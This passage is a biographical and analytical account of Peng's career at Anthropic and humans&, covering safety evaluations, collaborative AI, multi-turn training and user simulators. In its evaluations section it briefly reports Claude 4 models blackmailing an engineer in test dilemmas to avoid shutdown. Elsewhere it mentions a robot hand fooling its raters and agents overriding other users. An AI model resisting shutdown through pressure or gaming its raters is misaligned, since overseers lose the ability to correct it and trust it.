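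In February 2024 she spent two weeks at Constellation, an AI safety research centre, and three months later she joined Anthropic. Her work on robots overlapped with this move. She started two internships, one of them at a robotics institute, between the Open Philanthropy fellowship and the visit to Constellation, and she was still presenting her robot papers at ICLR, another machine learning conference, in the month she joined Anthropic.

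### Peng's work at Anthropic

In May 2024, Peng wrote on her website that she had started at Anthropic and would be "working to help make models safer". This short statement of what she expected to do is the only first-hand account of her job.

Peng's MATS mentor profile is more specific and describes her as leading national security safety evaluations at Anthropic. Mentors commonly supply or approve such profiles, so this is good evidence that she held the role, but the profile gives no dates for it. Press reports about humans& emphasize different work, crediting her with reinforcement learning and post-training on Claude 3.5 to Claude 4.5. *Post-training*, which includes RLHF, is the training a language model receives after its initial training on large amounts of text, and it shapes how the model behaves for users.

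These accounts are compatible. The same people can test a model and help to train it, so Peng may have done both at once or moved from one to the other. The press version covers almost her entire time at the company, since Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a month after she arrived, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It is also the least direct of the three accounts, and a credit for so many models gives little indication of how much she contributed to each.

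### What the safety evaluations measure

A *safety evaluation* tests whether a model can do, or will help with, something dangerous. AI companies describe the results in system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 shows the range of these evaluations. In the cyber evaluations, the models tried to find flaws in websites, break weak encryption, take control of vulnerable programs and attack networks. Other evaluations tested whether the models could do AI research, with tasks that included training a language model, writing a compiler, and using reinforcement learning to control a four-legged robot.

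Tests like these check for dangerous abilities, which a model may have even if it normally refuses to use them. A high score is fairly direct evidence of an ability, but a low score is harder to interpret because the model might have done better with different instructions or tools. Casper and colleagues make the general point in their survey that passing an evaluation does not prove a model safe.

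The results affected both whether and how Anthropic released a model. Under the policy it followed in 2025, models with stronger dangerous abilities required stronger safeguards, including protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter standard than Claude Sonnet 4 because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would give meaningful help to someone trying to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, though it had not established that the model could do so. This policy may no longer be current, as TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026) reports that the company has since loosened its commitments.

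National security evaluations are also difficult because a private company may not be allowed to know what a dangerous answer looks like. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* gives this as the reason for the company's partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which began in April 2024, the month before Peng joined. The partners first assessed whether Claude models increased the risk of nuclear proliferation. They later built a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmless and concerning ones, and it was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes similar work with American and British government institutes, whose staff bring expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. This work falls within the field that MATS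 says Peng led, but her title alone doesn't show which projects she worked on.

Evaluations can also reveal problems that developers then try to fix in post-training. Anthropic wrote on its Alignment Science Blog in 2026 that Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment it assessed during training. It found, among other problems, that models placed in fictional dilemmas sometimes took extreme actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The company concluded that its safety training had to improve, but at first it didn't know what was causing the failures or which remedies would work beyond the tested scenarios. The press credits Peng with the post-training of models including Claude 4, but that doesn't establish that she worked on this problem or on the changes that followed.

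## Founding humans&amp; in 2025 and leaving in 2026

Peng left Anthropic in the autumn of 2025 and co-founded humans& with Eric Zelikman, Georges Harik, Yuchen He and Noah Goodman. Zelikman and Yuchen He came from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, where they helped build the chatbot Grok. Harik was one of Google's first employees, and Goodman is a Stanford professor who studies how people reason and use language.

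Reports differ on the month humans& was founded. Particle.news' *Humans& Lands $480 Million Seed at $4.48 Billion Valuation* gives September 2025. Bowden (2026), in *New AI Startup Humans& Raises $480M Seed at $4.8B Valuation*, called the company three months old on 21 January 2026, which points to October. The investment firm Scale Venture Partners dates its first investment to October, so the company existed by then, and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Announcing our investment in humans&*, writes that the firm invested before the founders had found an office. September is more likely, since "three months" could easily be rounded or counted from the first investment. Ramakrishnan names only Zelikman and Harik as founders, so perhaps those two started before the others joined.

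The company launched publicly on 20 January 2026 and announced a seed round, a start-up's first large sale of shares, of $480 million at a valuation of $4.48 billion. SV Angel and Harik led the round, according to Chowdhry (2026), in *Humans& Raises $480 Million Seed Funding At $4.48 Billion Valuation*. Nvidia, Jeff Bezos, Google's venture fund GV and Laurene Powell Jobs's Emerson Collective also invested. At that valuation, the investors would own about a tenth of the company. In March the law firm Goodwin (2026), which advised humans& on the deal, put the total at over $500 million and the valuation at about $4.5 billion. More investors may have joined after January, since a round can stay open after its announcement.

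Humans& had about 20 employees at the time. Peng told Crunchbase News that the company expected to spend most of the money on computing power, which helps explain why such a small company raised so much.

### Peng's case against autonomy

Peng explained her move in an interview with the *New York Times* that January. According to the article's opening, reproduced in Telecomlive's *An AI startup says it wants to empower workers, not replace them*, she was part of an Anthropic team that tried to stop the company's technology from lying or damaging users' mental health. The article reports that she came to see a much larger problem: Anthropic, like many other AI companies, was trying to build technology that would systematically replace people at work.

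That is the reporter's summary. Peng's own words, as quoted in Landymore's *Grinning Wolf Tells Little Red Riding Hood That Her Safety Is His Top Priority*, are narrower. She said that Anthropic was training its model to work autonomously and loved to point out that the model had worked on a task alone for eight, 24 or 50 hours. "That was never my motivation," she said. "I think of machines and humans as complementary."

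Objecting to autonomy differs somewhat from accusing a company of wanting to replace workers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly predicted that AI would eliminate a large share of entry-level office jobs. That shows that the company expected some replacement, but a company can expect an effect, and warn about it, without aiming for it. Peng's complaint about long autonomous runs is easier to defend than the accusation because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's intentions.

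Researchers who study human-AI teams usually call a person and a model complementary if the two do better together than either would alone. In Peng's 2022 hiring study, the trained models always did better alone than with a person. But participants could only accept or ignore a recommendation, and they couldn't question the model or tell it anything, so a better design might have produced a better team. Her statement therefore makes more sense as an aim for designers than as a description of what happens when people use AI.

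Peng also told TechCrunch that companies were coming to the end of a first phase of scaling, in which they had used more and more computing power and data to make models good at answering questions. She thought that in the next phase ordinary users would be working out what to do with the models. Zelikman made a similar point to the *New York Times*, saying that questioning and answering would not lead to people doing more together.

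They were right that the industry was moving beyond question-answering, but much of it moved towards the long autonomous runs that Peng disliked. VentureBeat's *Is China picking back up the open source AI baton?* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai designed its GLM-5.1 model to work alone on one task for up to eight hours. A Z.ai leader said that agents could manage about 20 steps at the end of the previous year and that GLM-5.1 could manage 1,700. Steps are a crude measure, because an agent can take many without making progress, and the figures come from the company selling the model. Still, agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and a user who can hand over a whole day's work may not want a collaborator that needs attention throughout.

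This is the strongest reply to Peng. It makes it harder to argue that collaboration is what most customers will pay for, but it doesn't refute her preference for AI that works with people, since she never said that autonomous agents would fail.

Longer autonomous runs can also make some collaboration more valuable. Suppose that an agent is 90% sure what its user wants, that a wrong guess wastes the whole run, and that answering a question takes the user two minutes. On a ten-minute task, guessing wastes an average of one minute, so the agent should go ahead. On an eight-hour task, guessing wastes an average of 48 minutes, so the agent should ask unless it is more than 99.6% sure. This calculation favors asking because it counts the agent's time as equal to the user's, and machine time is often cheaper. But it suggests that a good autonomous agent needs some of the skills that humans& wanted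 to teach, at least at the start of a task.

### Whether a collaborative model replaces fewer workers

A model that works with people can still reduce the number of people an employer needs. If ten employees each produce 25% more with an AI collaborator, eight can do the work that ten did before. Their jobs then depend on whether customers buy more when the work becomes cheaper.

In a simple model, labour is the only cost, wages stay the same and any saving goes into lower prices. If each worker's output is multiplied by $A$, employment changes by a factor of

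$$\frac{L_1}{L_0}=A^{\varepsilon-1}$$

Here $L_0$ and $L_1$ are employment before and after, and $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. With the 25% gain, $A$ is 1.25. An elasticity of 2 would turn 100 jobs into 125, and an elasticity of 0.5 would turn them into about 89. The result is the same whether the AI works beside people or alone for part of the day, if it raises output per worker by the same amount. The result changes when an agent can do the entire job, because the employer then no longer needs more workers to produce more.

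The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson draw a finer distinction than the one between collaboration and autonomy. According to MIT Sloan, they identify five types of technology that affect workers and consider only one, technology that creates new tasks, unambiguously good for them. For example, a data centre technician who once inspected equipment and answered alarms may now do work that requires more expertise, interpreting streams of operational data and making decisions across several systems while AI flags hazards and suggests the next step.

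It is not obvious that the product humans& described would do this. Scale Venture Partners says the company's models would help users clarify what they want, propose plans, negotiate trade-offs and keep track of context. Project managers, coordinators and executive assistants spend much of their day on those tasks. A model that did them well might let a team take on projects it could not have organised before, or it might let the team do without a coordinator. The customer would decide which, however good the founders' intentions, because the customer chooses how many people to employ.

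One could also predict the opposite about autonomy. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, told Platformer that the title "software engineer" could start to disappear by the end of the year. But he predicted that 100 times more people would write code, directly or through agents, as designers and managers began building software themselves. In terms of the formula, he expects demand for software to be very elastic. Anthropic sells the agents, so he has an interest in this forecast, just as humans& has an interest in the idea that its approach is kinder to workers.

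Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who has long argued for human-centred AI, told the *New York Times* that the fundamental principle is to ensure human control. The case for collaborative design is stronger on control than on employment. Someone who answers questions and approves plans during a task has more chances to change its direction than someone who sees only the result. But keeping a person in control does not necessarily protect jobs, because one person may control a system that does the work of fifty.

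### Training for a whole conversation

Ordinary chatbot training can discourage questions. If raters judge one reply at a time, a plausible answer usually looks more helpful than a request for more information. Humans& planned to train on long interactions instead, so that a reply could earn credit for what it made possible later. In general terms, such training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

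$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at turn $t$ and $T$ is the number of turns. The person's replies are part of what the expectation averages over, since the model's choice of words affects what the person says next.

Suppose someone asks for a launch plan, which could mean a schedule or a marketing strategy, and the model assigns a 60% probability to a schedule. A correct guess scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so guessing averages 0.6, while asking which one the person meant scores 0 on that turn. If training counts only that turn, the model learns to guess. If it also counts the next turn, when the person has answered and the model scores 1, asking does better, with a total of 0.9 after a 0.1 penalty for the user's trouble. Peng's household robots had a simpler version of this behaviour, asking their owner when a preference was unclear.

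Memory extends the same idea beyond one conversation. A model that remembers that this user always means a schedule doesn't need to ask again. But memory can also preserve a mistake, or a preference the user has since abandoned, and the model then has to notice when to ask again.

Working with several people is harder, because they know different things and their wishes may conflict. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, suggests that current models are not good at this. It used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba to compare a single agent serving everyone with a separate agent for each user. The simulated users shared resources such as a budget or a group food order. The group did worse with separate agents in all four environments. Some agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported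 claims about other people.

The remedies depended on the task. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped agents share a budget. For group orders, stopping agents from ordering before they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than running them again. These results support the view at humans& that coordination is a separate skill, which agents won't necessarily gain by getting better at their own tasks. They also favour something close to the company's design, in which one model helps a whole group. But a single agent has to decide whose wishes count when people disagree, and a single reward model has the same problem with a minority of raters.

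### Practising on simulated people

Reinforcement learning may need many thousands of conversations, and real people are too slow and expensive to supply them all. Developers therefore train an assistant model using a *user simulator*, another model trained to behave like a person. The simulator receives a goal, such as planning a trip on a limited budget, and writes the user's side of the conversation. After several turns, a grader scores the outcome.

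The easiest way to make a simulator is to tell an ordinary chatbot to play a user. But chatbots have learned to be clear, patient and cooperative, while real users often write half a sentence, forget an important detail or change their minds. Training the simulator on real users' messages can make it behave more like them, although a realistic style doesn't guarantee realistic decisions.

An assistant may then learn habits that work only on the simulator, much as the robot hand learned to fool its raters. If the simulated user answers every question without complaint, the assistant has little reason to stop asking. But if one in five real users gave up at each question, only about a third would remain after five.

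Simulating particular people is harder still. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports that digital twins, AI models of specific individuals, don't yet reproduce the views of the people they represent. An assistant can probably still learn something useful from a less accurate simulator, because it needs to practise on plausible users, not copies of real ones. But the finding is a reason not to treat a simulated user's approval as evidence that a real user would approve. The most direct test of a simulator is to train an assistant with it and see how well the assistant works with people.

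### Peng's departure and the company's first models

Peng left humans& on 29 July 2026, about ten months after its founding and six months after its public launch. It is unclear why she left or what she has done since. In her January interviews, she explained why she joined the company, but those interviews are not evidence of a later disagreement.

On 20 October, twelve weeks after her departure, humans& released Ampersand v0.1. The company had trained it from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with a user simulator called Persimmon. It then released an assistant called Boba on 22 October and Ampersand Tutor on 30 October.

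Humans& built its collaborative model on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai offers for download under its own licence. GLM-5.3 is a successor to GLM-5.1, which Z.ai had promoted for its long autonomous runs, so the starting model came from a family designed partly for the kind of work that Peng had criticised. The choice makes practical sense, since a collaborator also needs to write, plan and use tools, and a small company can save a great deal of computing power by starting from a model that already does these things. However, it is a more modest approach than training models "from the ground up", as Scale Venture Partners had described the company's plan.

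It also means that Ampersand's abilities come partly from Z.ai, so a high score for Ampersand alone can't show how much the practice with Persimmon contributed. Measuring that would require comparing Ampersand with GLM-5.3 on the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. The comparison would preferably use a simulator other than Persimmon, since Ampersand might otherwise do better only because it had adapted to Persimmon's response patterns.

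The results humans& has published for these models come from tests with simulated users or an AI student. Such tests are useful during development because researchers can repeat them easily and give every model the same users. They can't show that the models help real people work together, let alone that employers who adopt the models will keep more staff.

The AI student is a particularly uncertain substitute for a human one. A tutor succeeds if a person understands the material and can still use it weeks later. An AI student may already have learned the material in training, and it doesn't get bored or embarrassed about being confused. If it answers a test correctly right after a lesson, it may be drawing on an explanation still in its context. A trial with human students would need to test them before the lessons, after them, and again after a delay, and compare them with students who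 had a different tutor.

Some of the work behind these releases may have begun while Peng was at the company, and their emphasis on asking questions and learning from users resembles her earlier research. But Goodman and Zelikman had related interests, so the resemblance is not evidence that the work was hers. There is no good basis for crediting her with Ampersand, Persimmon, Boba or Ampersand Tutor.
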